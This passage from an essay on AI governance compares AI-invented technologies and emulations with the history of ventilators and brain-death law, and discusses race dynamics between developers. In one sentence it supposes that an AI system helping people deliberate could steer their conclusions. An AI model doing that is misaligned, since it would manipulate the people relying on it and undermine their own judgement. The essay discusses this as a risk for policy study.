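People could let AI systems invent technologies but decide for themselves whether to use them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah suggested that an AI system that follows human norms might develop new technologies for people to deploy after safety checks. He called this a new line of thought and didn't know whether it would work.

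Reviewing a new technology before deployment would at least prevent an AI system from changing everyone's circumstances on its own. But a review before the first ventilators were used would probably have approved them, since they kept people alive and the hard cases appeared only later. With emulation, the problem would arise even before deployment, because researchers would have to run an emulation to find out whether it works, and that would already create a being whose status nobody has settled.

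Introducing a technology in small, reversible steps is more useful when its problems only appear in practice. This approach resembles the side-effect methods that keep options open. For example, a hospital could have tried ventilators on a few patients and then stopped buying them.

Anyone could switch off a patient's life-support machine, but until a court ruling in 1976 American law hadn't established that a family could make this decision for the patient. So an action may be physically reversible even though people don't agree that reversing it is permissible. The same could happen with emulations if the first few asked not to be switched off. Starting with a small number would limit how many people the problem affected, but it would still be unclear what to do about them.

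Slowing down gives people time to form views through experience. Shah thinks we should let people live in a new situation before we try to establish what they value there. The number of open questions at any time is roughly the number that arrive each year multiplied by the years it takes to settle one. If each takes 12 years, as the model law on brain death did, one new question every decade leaves about one open at a time. One a year leaves 12, and ten a year leaves 120.

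AI systems already contribute to research in mathematics and biology, so this is becoming a practical problem. They could make new questions arise faster while courts and committees work at their usual speed. Introducing new technologies more slowly would reduce the backlog, but everyone who could have benefited in the meantime would miss out on those benefits.

AI could also help people settle questions faster. Shah describes methods in which an AI system breaks a question into parts and works through far more arguments than a person has time for. For example, the system might look for a principle for voting by copied people that preserves what we like about equality but prevents one person from deciding an election. He points out that these methods imitate only explicit reasoning, so they could miss intuitions people can't put into words. The system would also have many chances to influence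 the conclusion.

When people deliberate before a technology exists, they may commit themselves to an answer before they know enough, which is another weakness and one that Beecher recognised in his argument against early laws. They could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance on a procedure instead of an answer, including who decides, who may refuse and when to reconsider.

They may not need one answer for everybody, either. Since 1991, New Jersey has let families refuse a declaration of brain death if they can document that their religion rejects it. Veatch and Lainie Ross would go further and let people choose their own criterion for death. Bernat worries that this would create chaos in intensive care units. Individual choice would be easier for something like the letters, where one person's decision has little effect on others, than for emulations, who might vote, work and have offspring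 alongside people who didn't accept them as people.

### Developers who don't wait

The common objection to all of these measures is that careful developers will lose to careless ones. Suppose one company limits itself to the top 1% of trusted designs while its rival searches for a one-in-a-million design. If the rival's product is better, the rival gets the customers and the money to build the next one. The careful company then drops out of the market, and the world still faces the rival's risks.

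A careless rival may also have an easier technical task. On AXRP, Armstrong mentioned Nate Soares's idea that at some point it will become much easier to extend an AI system's capabilities to new situations than to extend its values. A careful developer needs to extend both before release, but the rival can release its system once it has extended the capabilities.

The history of brain death gives the objection some support. The surgeons in Virginia operated before there was an agreed standard, and the court later accepted the one they had used. Kansas had changed its law even before that ruling, partly to protect transplant doctors. People who act first can influence how everyone else settles an undefined case, because patients, hospitals and careers already depend on the answer by the time others decide. If a developer waits for society to decide, a competitor might in effect decide first.

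A careful developer can reduce the total risk by stopping, even if its competitor carries on. If two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 10%. But this benefit disappears if a third company hires the same engineers and takes its place, so it depends on how easily others can replace the developer that stops.

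Delaying a new technology gives people time to think about it only if nobody else releases it in the meantime. If there is an 80% chance that somebody else will release it almost immediately, a developer who waits a year has only a 20% chance of giving people that year. Even that chance could be very valuable if the technology may never be safe to undo, but it probably wouldn't be for a minor improvement to an existing product.

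Developers could also apply the strictest limits only where they matter most. Taylor proposed a "targeted-impact" version of her method, which keeps a system's impact low in a chosen domain but not necessarily elsewhere. A company might let its system search freely for faster code while restricting plans that involve creating emulations. This would reduce the competitive disadvantage, but someone would have to identify the dangerous domains in advance.

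The strongest reply to the concern that careful companies will lose to their rivals is a rule that applies to everybody. Taylor of Kansas argued that a clear law would help doctors innovate because they would know what they could do without ending up in court. After 1980, the medical and legal associations dropped their competing proposals and supported the same act. A shared limit on AI development could similarly let companies be careful without falling behind, which would give them less reason to lobby against it.

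That agreement was easier to reach than one on AI would be. Hospitals in different states weren't competing to define death, and a state that adopted the law late gained no lasting advantage over the others. The agreement also didn't extend to Canada, where the law reform commission published a similar model in 1981 but only Manitoba adopted it. A limit on AI would need agreement between countries that expect to gain from breaking it, and a way to check whether they had.
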